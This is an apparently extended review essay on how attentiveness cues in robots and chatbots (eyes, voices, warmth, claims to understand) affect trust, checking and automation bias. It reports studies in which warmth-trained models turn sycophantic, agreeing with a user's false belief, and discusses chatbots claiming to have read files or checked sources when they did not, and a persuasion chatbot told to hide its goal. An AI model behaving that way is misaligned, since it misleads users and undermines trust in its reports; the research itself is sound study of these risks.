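These figures do not support the conclusion in the paper's abstract that displayed reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so if anything it helped them tell the two apart. Only people who saw the defence written afterwards accepted more wrong answers, and that four-point difference is well within chance because each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers.

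When people said the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, but only 56% of those they accepted were right.

The two experiments may differ because the reasoning was flawed in different ways. A failed attempt at a physics problem may contain hesitations or steps that don't follow, which a reader can notice without being able to solve the problem. The hiring AI's reasoning could be coherent and still leave out personality fit.

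*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Each of the 800 participants read one AI judgement about a moral situation and the reasoning behind it, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. They reported one in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself and 66% where it included an invented detail, but only 39% where it left out something important. Since they also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound versions, the true detection rate for omissions was probably lower. A confident tone made people less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system, so a questionnaire about trust would not have detected its effect.

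### Voices, pronouns and apparent intelligence

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, varied two humanlike features of a simulated language model. It answered 20 questions about topics such as medication, travel and cooking, either in text alone or in text with a synthetic voice. It introduced each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The answers were otherwise identical for all 2,165 participants.

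People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although the voice added no information. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were generally no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" made information about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but made information about careers seem less accurate and riskier.

Neither feature is strictly an attentiveness cue. Recorded train announcements, for example, use a voice without listening to anyone. The simulated model did show one such cue, three dots for a second and a half before each answer, but every participant saw it, so the experiment could not measure its effect. A later analysis, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), again found that a voice made answers seem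 more accurate, this time across four generations. The youngest adults trusted the system least, with or without the voice.

Other researchers have asked which impressions of a chatbot are associated with relying on it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 people decide which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The participants then saw what they believed was ChatGPT's answer and could change their own. The advice actually came from earlier participants, so it was right about as often as they were (62%).

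People switched their answer in 58% of the cases where the advice disagreed with them. On average, switching neither helped nor harmed them, because the advice was as accurate as they were and each question had two possible answers, so when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. People did not become more cautious with experience, but nobody told them which answers were right.

The participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Those who gave it higher ratings for intelligence, a group of traits that included attention, memory and reasoning, took its advice more often. Those who thought it more capable of feelings such as happiness and guilt took its advice slightly less often. People who thought it might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to follow its advice.

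These are correlations, and people may rate ChatGPT as more intelligent because they already rely on it. But they suggest that on factual questions, a cue that makes a chatbot seem to understand the problem may increase reliance more than one that makes it seem to care. Emotional cues could matter more when someone asks about a divorce. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, found that both kinds of impression predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions. Their predictors included competence, warmth and cognitive empathy (grasping what another person thinks or feels).

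### Training a model to be warmer

So far, the cues have left the quality of the answers alone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, show that training a model to produce a warmer style can also make its answers worse. Their procedure had four stages:

1. They collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, which contained 3,667 replies.
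2. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings. It had instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same.
3. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself.
4. They compared each warm model with its original on questions that had known answers.

The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions:

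| Questions | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues found an average increase in error rate of 7.43 percentage points. This is substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worse conditions.

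The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and was 11 points when it stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The original models also made more errors when users stated false beliefs, but the warm ones were about 40% more likely to agree with them. In one example, a user who is feeling down says she thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm model replies that it is sorry she feels that way and that she is right.

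Further tests make it unlikely that the training had simply damaged the models. The warm versions refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only to 6.99 points.

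Models trained on the same conversations in a cold style stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate, so training on new replies alone did not cause the errors. Telling a model to be warm had an effect similar to training it to be warm, but smaller and less consistent.

The preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, had a more categorical title than the published version and tested the cold style on only two models. The published version added GPT-4o to that test. The share of comparisons in which the cold models made significantly fewer errors than the warm ones fell from about 90% to 79%, but the main result hardly changed.

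These results do not establish that a current chatbot loses seven points of accuracy because it is friendly. The warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. The rewriting could also have removed some necessary corrections, although the researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The five models all date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Ibrahim and colleagues do not claim that every way of making a model warm will reduce its accuracy, and they suggest that developers could try rewarding both qualities together.

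Warmth training can increase overtrust both by making a model less accurate and by making people more likely to believe it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is right 80% of the time and people believe 80% of what it tells them. Warmth training lowers its accuracy to 73%, and its kinder manner raises belief to 85%. Belief now exceeds accuracy by 12 points, seven of which come from the drop in accuracy. A test that measured only trust would detect just the five-point rise in belief. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the models' errors but not whether people believed them, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

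The warm model's reply about the flat Earth was attentive, since it responded to both the user's sadness and her belief. She would be wrong to infer from this that the answer was reliable, and a contingent cue would not prevent that mistake.

### Claims to have read or checked

"I understand" is hard to prove false because people disagree about what understanding would mean in a machine. Claims to have read a file, run some code or checked a source are easier to test, because the system's own records usually show whether those events happened. But in a typical chatbot, the language model writes the claim while other software opens the file or runs the code, so the claim can appear when the event never took place.

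Cox and colleagues deliberately created a clear example in their experiment. In one case, the expert "thinking" described the chatbot as "relying on evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The set-up gave the model no studies to consult, and its suggestions came from the same prompt used for participants who saw no such claim. One participant said the display "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources". The advice may well have reflected psychology that GPT-4o had learned in training, but the same was true of the advice given to everyone else.

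Displayed reasoning can contain similar claims, such as a line about double-checking a calculation. Palod and colleagues cite research showing that models do not always follow the reasoning they display, and that correct reasoning and correct answers are only loosely related. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of the original text. A user who reads that the model checked a figure may therefore be reading a model's summary of reasoning that may itself be a poor guide to how the model got its answer.

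The rate of such false claims has to be measured separately for each model and version, because further training can raise or lower it. The tenant's test with a cake recipe in place of her lease would catch a chatbot that claims to have read whatever she uploads. A subtler version would be to remove only the page with the break clause and count how often the chatbot still claims to have read the lease carefully.

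### Restatement as an honest cue

Some replies are much harder to produce without the processing they suggest. Suppose the tenant writes three rambling paragraphs, and the chatbot replies, "You want to move out in March, but your landlord says you need to give six months' notice, and you think the lease says two." The chatbot could not have got all of this right by chance, so an accurate restatement is close to an index of having processed the message.

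Suppose the tenant starts with a belief of 0.5 that the chatbot has processed her message. An "I understand" that appears regardless leaves her belief there, like the bench robot's eye contact. If the chatbot gives an accurate restatement 90% of the time when it has processed the message and 2% of the time when it hasn't, her belief should rise to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98

These figures are invented, but the contrast should hold for any message with enough detail. It would be weaker for a short or predictable message. For example, a chatbot that replies "You're feeling stressed about work" to someone who has mentioned a deadline could be making a safe guess.

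A restatement is also useful when it is wrong. If the chatbot writes that the landlord wants two months' notice, the tenant can correct the mistake before the chatbot gives any advice. Replying "I understand" would hide the mistake, and so would repeating her sentences word for word, because a program can copy text without working out what it means. A restatement in new words, or one that draws out a consequence she did not mention, is better evidence that the chatbot understood her.

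She has to read it, though, and Park and colleagues' results suggest she could miss an omission. If the chatbot leaves out that she has already given notice, the rest may look right. She should be better at noticing this than their participants were, since the account is of her own situation. No experiment described here has tested whether people can tell accurate restatements from inaccurate ones, or whether they trust a chatbot less after an inaccurate one.

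A restatement is also evidence only about the material it restates. The tenant's own message contained everything in the chatbot's summary, so the summary is no evidence that the model has read the lease. To show that it had, the model would have to quote the break clause, which she could then check against the lease. Even an accurate quotation would not guarantee that the model had interpreted the clause correctly.

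People may not make much use of such evidence when they have it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links a model's claims about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 people who tried it trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. Several were short of time and edited little of what the model gave them.

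## Whether people watch and check less

The PaperTrail result suggests that people's behaviour does not always follow their trust. An experiment in which people trust an attentive robot more therefore does not show that they will watch it less, so researchers have to measure oversight directly.

### Measuring oversight

One method is to record where people look. An eye tracker logs fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and software counts how many fall on the robot's arm, on its face or on the person's own work. At the assembly bench, this would show how often the worker looks at the arm and for how long. It would not show whether she takes in what she sees, or whether she notices the arm out of the corner of her eye.

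Another method is to count optional checks. Ullrich and colleagues recorded how often the owners of imaginary cats drove to the village to check. A chatbot study could count how often a tenant who has asked about the break clause in her lease opens the lease to read it herself. The check has to take time or effort, as the drive did, or she has no reason to skip it.

The measure most directly relevant to safety is whether people catch a failure, and how quickly. It yields little data per person because people relax only if the machine rarely fails, and after one failure they watch more closely for the next.

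Trust ratings are a poor substitute for any of these. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, cite a review that found an average correlation of only 0.11 between people's trust in a machine and how much they depended on it. Squaring that figure shows that the two share about 1% of their variation.

Compliance has a different weakness as a measure, because it doesn't show whether people checked the answer. If two tenants accept a chatbot's wrong date for the break clause, they count as equally compliant, even if one misread the lease and the other never opened it. Someone who checks a correct answer before accepting it also counts the same as someone who accepts it without checking.

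### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists studied lapses in checking long before robots' eyes became a concern. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews two problems that researchers had mostly treated separately. Complacency means checking an automated system too seldom and missing its failures. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight in a decision and discounting evidence against it. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both largely through attention.

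"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. A worker with nothing else to do would probably watch the robot arm, but a worker at a bench also has to find tools and may watch it less.

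*Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of whether language models trust software tools too much, summarises the two kinds of error that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as the tenant would if she gave notice on the wrong date because the chatbot told her to. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not point out, such as a penalty for leaving early that the chatbot never mentioned. Experiments on attentive robots have mostly counted errors of commission, but the lapse at the bench is more like an error of omission.

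The problem persists with newer machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnoses. How strong the bias is and how long it lasts seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for mistakes. According to the report, people's first experiences with a system also strongly shape how they use it later. If so, an attentive manner might matter most when someone first starts using a machine, though this is conjecture.

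### Eyes as a distraction

In *Impact of Anthropomorphic Robot Design on Trust and Attention in Industrial Human-Robot Interaction*, Onnasch and Hildebrandt (2021) tracked the gaze of people working with an industrial robot that had either a humanlike or a plain design. The humanlike design drew their gaze away from the areas that mattered for the task, which suggests that it distracted them. It did not raise trust, and people considered the humanlike robot less reliable.

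A trust questionnaire alone would have missed this distraction, which Pilacinski and colleagues also suspected with the virtual Baxter's eyes.

According to *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (2023), a robot's eyes may distract people when they are purely decorative and do not correspond to its motion. The paper tests whether designers could make use of the way eyes draw people's gaze. Thirty-nine people watched a screen on which arrows, photographed human eyes or one of two simple drawn designs pointed to one of eight places. A letter then appeared in that place about 80% of the time. The drawn robot eyes shifted people's attention fastest.

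People also rated a pictured robot as more competent when it had the drawn eyes, though they had never seen it do any work. The pandemic halved the planned number of participants, leaving about ten for each design, so this finding needs to be replicated.

### Eyes that people hardly used

In a 2025 experiment, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch put drawn eyes on the screen of Sawyer, a real one-armed industrial robot. The arm reached for one of six coloured squares on a table, and 42 people had to predict which one by tapping the matching square on a tablet. The sooner they chose correctly, the more time they had for a memory task that followed. One group saw eyes that turned to the target a second before the arm moved, another saw arrows that did the same, and a third saw a black screen. During the middle block of trials, the eyes and arrows twice pointed to the wrong square.

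Only 9 of the 28 people who were shown eyes or arrows noticed that these had disagreed with the arm. But 20 of the 28 said they had used the cues never or only sometimes. Nobody had told them what the eyes and arrows were for, and some were still looking at the tablet when the cue first turned to the target. The low number who noticed is therefore not clear evidence of complacency, because people who ignore a robot's eyes are unlikely to notice when the eyes are wrong, and they have not trusted them too much.

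People who saw the eyes still took less time to first look at the correct square, an average of 2.87 seconds compared with 3.30 seconds for people who saw a black screen. Their predictions were not significantly faster, perhaps because they waited for the arm's movement to confirm the cue from the eyes.

Trust ratings fell after the first block, even though the robot made no errors in it, and rose after the later block despite its two misleading cues. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch think people at first mistook the arm's curved path for a fault and then got used to it. One participant thought the robot was "faking" a movement towards the wrong square.

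### Eyes that people knew how to read

For the 2026 experiments, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch told people that the eyes or arrows showed where the arm would go, and let them watch a demonstration. The cues also stayed on the target instead of following the arm for part of its movement. They ran the experiment twice, each time with 42 new people in three groups of 14. This time, 25 of the 28 people with a cue noticed the mismatch in the first sample, and 22 of 28 in the second.

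These are the averages for each group. The looks at the arm come from the middle block only:

| Measure | Sample | Eyes | Arrows | Black screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first look at the target | First | 2.51 s | 2.93 s | 3.27 s |
| | Second | 2.48 s | 2.59 s | 3.04 s |
| Time to correct prediction | First | 3.71 s | 4.08 s | 4.36 s |
| | Second | 3.58 s | 3.80 s | 4.15 s |
| Looks at the arm in six trials | First | 20.2 | 23.6 | 30.5 |
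| | Second | 18.4 | 25.3 | 24.8 |

The eyes helped most just before the misleading trials, when people shown the eyes made correct predictions 0.9 seconds sooner than people shown a black screen in the first sample, and 0.7 seconds sooner in the second. Predicting faster may have made them less accurate in the first sample, where they chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 95% for the other groups. In the second sample, all three groups were about equally accurate.

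After the two consecutive misleading trials, people shown eyes or arrows took longer to predict the target, and those shown eyes were no longer significantly faster than those shown a black screen. Much of the advantage returned in the last block. Across both samples, the effect of eyes on prediction speed, expressed as a correlation, was 0.43 before the misleading trials and 0.28 after them.

People who saw eyes on the screen looked at the arm about a third less often than people who saw a black screen in the first sample, and about a quarter less often in the second. Their looks were also shorter on average. Multiplying the number of looks by their average length gives a rough total looking time across six trials. In the first sample, this was 7 seconds with eyes and 11 seconds without, and in the second it was 5 and 10 seconds. The software could not follow the moving arm, so these figures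 cover the whole area the arm moved through.

After the misleading trials, people looked at the arm more. In the second sample, only the group shown eyes did so, and they no longer looked at it less than the other two groups did. They had evidently gone back to checking the arm itself.

Trust followed the robot's record this time. People rated it from 1 to 5 after each block:

| Sample | Cue | After the first block | After the misleading block | After the last block |
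|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eyes | 3.75 | 2.36 | 3.39 |
| | Arrows | 4.14 | 3.18 | 3.93 |
| | Black screen | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.96 |
| Second | Eyes | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.36 |
| | Arrows | 3.96 | 3.14 | 3.93 |
| | Black screen | 3.64 | 3.79 | 3.64 |

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch conclude that trust recovered fully, because ratings after the first and last blocks did not differ significantly. But with eyes, trust was still 0.36 points lower after the last block than after the first in one sample, and 0.46 points lower in the other. Groups of 14 are too small to rule out a lasting loss of that size.

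### Less watching without more trust

After the first block, people who saw a robot with eyes trusted it about as much as those who saw one with a black screen. In the next block, the group that saw eyes looked at the robot's arm less. So the eyes changed what people watched without first making them trust the robot more.

It is less clear that participants' oversight got worse. They had less reason to watch the arm because the eyes showed them what they needed to know, which was where the arm was going. Most of them also noticed when the eyes and the arm's movement didn't match. A worker who learns half a second sooner where an arm is heading has more time to move her hand. This is the strongest argument for putting eyes on an industrial robot, and it depends on the eyes showing the arm's actual next target.

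The experiments did not test whether people would catch a fault in the arm, because only the cue failed and nobody had to stop the robot. If the eyes point to the correct square but the arm swings too wide on the way there, someone watching the eyes might notice later than someone with a black screen, who has to watch the arm. Participants also reported the cue's errors only at the end of the session, so there is no record of how quickly they noticed them.

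Sawyer's eyes in Berlin looked at the work, whereas the bench robot's eyes look at the worker. She can't tell from eye contact where the arm will move next, so she would not get the benefit that people got from Sawyer's eyes. But a face that turns towards her could attract her gaze at least as strongly as Sawyer's eyes attracted theirs.

Arrows might give the same information with less distraction. People shown arrows looked at the arm as often as people shown a black screen in the second sample, but less often in the first. They also took somewhat longer to first look at the target than people shown eyes, so a designer who chose arrows might give up some speed.

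### Discounting a gaze that misleads

People seem to rely on a robot's gaze roughly in proportion to how accurate it has been, at least when they can see its mistakes. Perez-Osorio and colleagues call this the gaze-weighting heuristic. They use it to explain why people sorting cubes followed iCub's gaze mainly when it had been reliable and the choice was hard. People also relied less on Sawyer's eyes after two errors, which fits the same explanation.

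In both cases, the failures were easy to see, unlike those of the bench robot's gaze. The people sorting cubes lost points for mistakes, and Sawyer's arm went to a different square from the one its eyes had indicated.

It is also unclear whether the people sorting cubes checked less. The coloured bars were on the screen for more than four seconds before iCub turned its head, so they had time to reach their own view. Those who made extra mistakes when the robot was wrong may have studied the bars less carefully, or just as carefully before deferring to the robot. An eye tracker could have helped tell these explanations apart, but the team used one only in its other experiment.

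Nor was their weighting ideal, because on hard trials the reliable robot (right 80% of the time) was hardly better than people without useful help (79%). If their errors were independent, then whenever the two disagreed, the chance that the robot was right was

(0.80 × 0.21) / (0.80 × 0.21 + 0.20 × 0.79) ≈ 0.52

Deferring to the robot was therefore hardly better than tossing a coin. People may judge a partner by its record without comparing that record with their own.

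### What fewer checks cost

A small sum with invented figures shows what a fall in checking can do. Suppose a robot carries out 100 actions and gets 5 of them wrong. A worker checks some of the actions, without knowing which are more likely to be wrong, and always spots an error when she checks. On average,

errors missed = 5 × (1 − share of actions checked)

Suppose a robot makes 5 errors and the woman supervising it catches those in the actions she checks. If she checks 60% of the actions, she misses 2 errors on average. If a friendly face leads her to check only 30%, she misses 3.5, although the robot works no worse than before.

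She also makes 30 fewer checks, so she may be better off. The 1.5 extra errors outweigh that saving only if each error is worse than doing 20 checks. A bracket in the wrong tray probably isn't, but a crushed finger is far worse. Checking less is therefore not always a sign of complacency.

The quality of the checks matters as much as their number. If the worker checks 60% of the actions but does so quickly and catches only half of the errors in them, she again misses 3.5. A cue that made her checks less careful could therefore do as much harm as one that halved their number, and counting the checks would not detect that harm.

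With a good cue, a worker could check fewer actions and still catch more errors. Suppose the robot's eyes narrow whenever its software is unsure of its grip, and this happens on 30 actions that include 4 of the 5 errors. If the worker checks those 30, she misses 1 error, half as many as when she checked 60 actions at random.

### What researchers have not measured

Very few studies measure attentiveness cues and checking together. The Berlin experiments come closest, but Onnasch and Hildebrandt varied humanlike design more generally, and the Sawyer robot's eyes pointed at the work. Cohn and colleagues measured intention by asking people whether they would check a talking system's answers elsewhere. The experiments with the robotic dog and the drone adviser recorded whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they looked for evidence against it.

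No published experiment seems to have measured how long people take to notice a robot arm's failure after the robot has made eye contact with them. The equipment in Berlin would be enough to do this. One group could work beside a robot whose eyes followed their face, another beside one whose eyes showed the arm's next target, and a third beside one with a blank screen. All three robots would make the same few errors, and participants would have their own tasks, since complacency mainly appears when people are busy.

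No one appears to have traced an accident in ordinary use to a robot's eye contact or a chatbot's claim to understand. Robots with eyes, including Baxter and Sawyer, have been on sale for years, so there has been some opportunity for accidents. But both were built to work close to people, and a collision with one is less likely to cause serious injury than a collision with a conventional industrial arm.

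The lack of known cases in which attentiveness cues led to harm is weak evidence that the cues are safe. After a robot arm injures a worker, an investigator may examine its sensors and software but never ask what the worker thought the eyes on its screen meant. A tenant who acts on a machine's wrong answer seldom leaves a record of why she believed it. Even if the injured worker said that the robot had been looking at her, the investigator would still need to know how often people reached past the same arm without looking when its screen was off.

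## Tests of design changes and disclosure

Switching the screen off is also the simplest remedy. It acts on step 1 of the chain from cue to unchecked machine, because a worker who sees no eyes can't infer anything from them. Other remedies keep the cue and try to make it accurate, explain it, or get people to check the machine anyway. Researchers have tested only some of these remedies, and have rarely measured how often people check the machine.

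### Removing the cue

Any experiment that compares a machine with and without a cue also tests the effect of removing the cue, and the results vary a great deal. In the drone simulation, people deferred to an unresponsive robot almost as often as to the responsive ones. But students whose robotic dog had searched badly trusted it much less if it was also inattentive. Removing the cue may therefore help most when people have already seen the machine perform badly.

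The harm from removing an attentiveness cue depends on the cue's function. Ratings of the robot advisers in Nuremberg fell so little without eye contact that few companies would notice. Removing the eyes from the Sawyer robot in Berlin would do more harm, because they helped people predict where its arm would go. The bench robot's eyes only follow faces, so its designer could remove them without making coordination worse.

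Designers can't remove every cue of attentiveness. Huang and Moore (2022), in *Is honesty the best policy for mismatched partners?*, point out that people attribute mental states even to animated geometric shapes. If a faceless robot arm pauses, a worker might think it has noticed her.

### Tying the cue to what the machine does

Huang and Moore, writing about robots that talk, would rather match a robot's appearance, voice and behaviour to its real abilities. This acts on steps 2 and 3 by making people's inferences correct instead of preventing them. Two people with similar knowledge, skills and memory can leave a lot unsaid, but a robot with a human face and voice only looks like this kind of partner. Users then don't know how to speak to it, whether to adjust, or when to give up. Engineers often make the mismatch worse by building robots from ready-made parts of uneven quality, so a fluent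 voice might come with poor speech recognition. Huang and Moore give a better example in MiRo, an animal-like robot whose designers matched its voice to its body and behaviour.

This opinion paper leaves open how to measure a robot's honesty. It also accepts signals that are correct only "on average", which is too weak a standard for the assembly bench. A robot's lights, voice and gestures could all be accurate while its eye contact, the one cue the worker uses as she reaches across, is inaccurate.

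The golf cart's eyes and Sawyer's eyes both depended on what the machine was about to do, and both helped people coordinate with it. But no published experiment seems to have compared eye contact that depends on the machine's next action with the same eye contact produced by a face tracker, and counted how often people checked the machine.

An accurate cue can also be dangerous, because people are right to rely on it until it fails, as the car's light did in the Leeds simulator. Accurate cues would probably also make machines less comfortable to use. A bench robot that made eye contact only while its arm was tracking the worker's hand might not look at her for most of the day, and a voice assistant that said "mhm" only when it had processed the words might leave awkward silences.

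### Showing what the machine can perceive

Designers can also correct step 2 by showing people the limits of a robot's senses. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tried this with the robot Pepper, whose camera covers only 54.4 degrees from side to side. People see across more than 180 degrees and tend to assume a robot does too.

Forty-one people wore a headset that draws virtual objects over the real room. They needed four items from a table in front of Pepper to finish a model aeroplane. If they thought Pepper could see an item, they asked for it, and otherwise they said they would fetch it themselves. Each person made one guess without any display, one with each of two displays on the robot's head, and a last one with one of the two displays that reached the table:

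| Display | Correct guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 81% | 6.6 s |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s |

The 66% is only slightly better than the 62.5% that a person would have scored by assuming that Pepper could see everything. Two of the four items were always in view, one was in view half of the time, and one never was.

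The improvements are promising but rest on few guesses. The 95% figure represents 19 of 20 people, and the blocks beside the eyes produced only two more correct guesses than no display. Wang and colleagues tested each display against a 50% success rate rather than against the no-display condition, so their statistics do not show which displays were better than having none.

People's confidence was about the same throughout. They rated it 5.7 out of 7 without a display, when a third of them were wrong, and 5.9 with the blocks on the table. This suggests that people don't notice when they have misjudged a robot's view and would not think to ask about it.

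A display can also mislead. Some people mistook the panels marking the edges of Pepper's view for two beams of vision, and wrongly concluded that Pepper could see only the objects inside the beams, the reverse of the truth. The headset's see-through images made this mistake more likely because objects behind the panels seemed to be lit up.

People took about five seconds longer to interpret the blocks on the table than the panels, but none of the displays increased the workload they reported. A manufacturer could build deeper eye sockets into the robot so that workers wouldn't need the headset. For the bench robot, a painted line around the parts bin might be enough to show that the arm's camera doesn't cover the worker's side.

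The experiment did not measure trust or checking. Field of view is also only part of attention, because software can ignore a hand that is in the camera's view.

### Warning of a likely failure

A machine can also signal when it is likely to do badly, which affects step 3, the inference that it is competent. Van den Brule and colleagues tested this in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction* (2016). In two experiments, a robot's gestures predicted poor performance for some participants but were uninformative for others. People who learned the connection stepped in straight after a warning gesture, which limited the effects of the robot's mistakes. They also rated the robot as more trustworthy, understandable and reliable than did those who saw uninformative gestures.

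These experiments are some of the best evidence for contingent cues of any kind, because they compared informative gestures with uninformative ones and recorded what people did. They also suggest that a manufacturer can let a robot admit its weaknesses without losing customers' trust.

The remedy works only if the software can detect when it is likely to fail, because people who learn to look for a warning take its absence as a sign that all is well. In the earlier example, the robot narrowed its eyes on 30 actions that included 4 of its 5 errors. If those 30 had included only 2 of the errors, a worker who checked only those actions would have missed 3 errors, compared with the 2 she missed when she checked 60 actions at random.

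Warnings also interrupt people, who would presumably learn to ignore them after too many false alarms. But the follow-ups to the staged fire suggested that a warning at the right moment may work where an earlier one does not.

### Telling people that it is a machine

Disclosure can mean at least three things. A designer can tell people that they are dealing with a machine, that the machine can be wrong, or that a particular gesture does not mean it is paying attention. These statements correct different mistakes, so testing one does not show whether the others work.

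Telling people "This is a machine" can affect step 2, but only if they think a human is listening. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a prominent label of the kind that European law now requires. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each had a short conversation with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure, another saw the AI label before and during the conversation, and a third saw the label and also read the chatbot's instructions, which were to persuade them with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

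| Disclosure | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and the experiment was large enough to rule out all but a small effect. The label also did not make the chatbot seem less warm or more manipulative. Almost 98% of people remembered the label afterwards, but they had nothing to learn from it because at least 98% of every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

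The instructions had a much larger effect because they told people something new. They act on step 3, where a person infers that the machine is well disposed towards her. People who read them rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, argued against it more in their heads, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. They did not cut the conversation short, although everyone had to stay for at least two rounds. The tenant might likewise learn little from an "AI" label, but a lot from a notice that her landlord's agent runs the chatbot and has told it to discourage early departures.

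However, the drop in persuasion does not by itself show that overtrust fell, because the experiment did not separate sound arguments from unsound ones and people may have discounted both. It also tested disclosure of the intent, the method and the instruction to hide the goal only together. People may pay less attention to such notices once they see them every day.

### Reminders during a conversation

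An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for chatbots in emotionally sensitive conversations to frequently remind users that they are talking to an AI system with clear limits. The reminder would cover both the fact that the chatbot is a machine and, in general terms, the fact that it can be wrong.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree in a 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises. They point to studies in which people formed strong attachments to chatbots they knew were not human. Some people confide in a chatbot because it is not human and so won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Reminding them that it is not human could therefore strengthen the attachment the reminder was supposed to weaken.

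They also fear that reminders could hurt isolated people by telling them that the one thing that makes them feel supported is not a person. They warn that in the most extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They do not oppose all reminders, and think the risk is lower in less emotional conversations.

The evidence that this kind of disclosure fails is stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's null result comes from a large randomised experiment, though it tested a policy debate, not companionship. The warning about harm rests on observations of attached users and a plausible argument, neither of which shows how often a reminder makes someone feel worse. A person can also be attached to a chatbot without overtrusting it, and may still check what it tells her about a medicine.

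Calling a robot a machine seems to have little effect on children. In *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent*, researchers introduced a robot to young children as either a machine or a social agent before a ten-minute game. They found only subtle differences in where the children looked, though more parents in the social group said their child had been less shy and more talkative with the robot.

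### Telling people that it can be wrong

A general warning, such as "This machine can be wrong," acts on step 3. People who received general warnings still overtrusted the robotic dog and the drone adviser, but neither experiment had an unwarned group for comparison, so the warnings may still have reduced overtrust.

A specific warning should be more useful, because it tells people when to overrule the machine. In the hiring experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang, participants who knew what the AI lacked still usually agreed with it. Much of that agreement may have been correct, and the experiment had no uninformed group either. Researchers could easily make this comparison by giving one group no warning, another a vague one, and a third the machine's actual error rate on the task.

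Such warnings do little to reduce comfort or coordination, which may be why they are so common. The main risk is that designers will add a warning instead of fixing the machine or the cue.

### Telling people that the gesture means nothing

The statement "these eyes follow your face, but the arm can't see you" best fits the bench robot, and it acts directly on step 2. No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of statement by itself.

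*Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (van Straten, Peter and colleagues, 2020) is the closest test. In this Dutch study, 144 children aged 8 and 9 each spent about 12 minutes with a NAO robot, which played a guessing game, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half of the children, she explained something the robot lacked, such as feelings, preferences or thoughts of its own. With the others, she spent about as long talking about unrelated things, such as fairy tales and football.

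Children who heard the explanations saw the robot as much less alive and less like themselves. Their trust in it averaged 3.89 out of 5, compared with 4.33 for the other children. It also varied more from child to child, which suggests that some lost a lot of trust and others hardly any. Their feelings of closeness to the robot did not change significantly.

A few of the explanations were about attention. The experimenter turned the robot around to show that it kept talking with its back to the child. When it pointed to where the child had been, she explained that it didn't know the child had moved. She also said, "Nao doesn't even know that we are here". These demonstrations showed that the robot's behaviour didn't depend on perceiving the child, much like the test in which someone covers a robot's camera.

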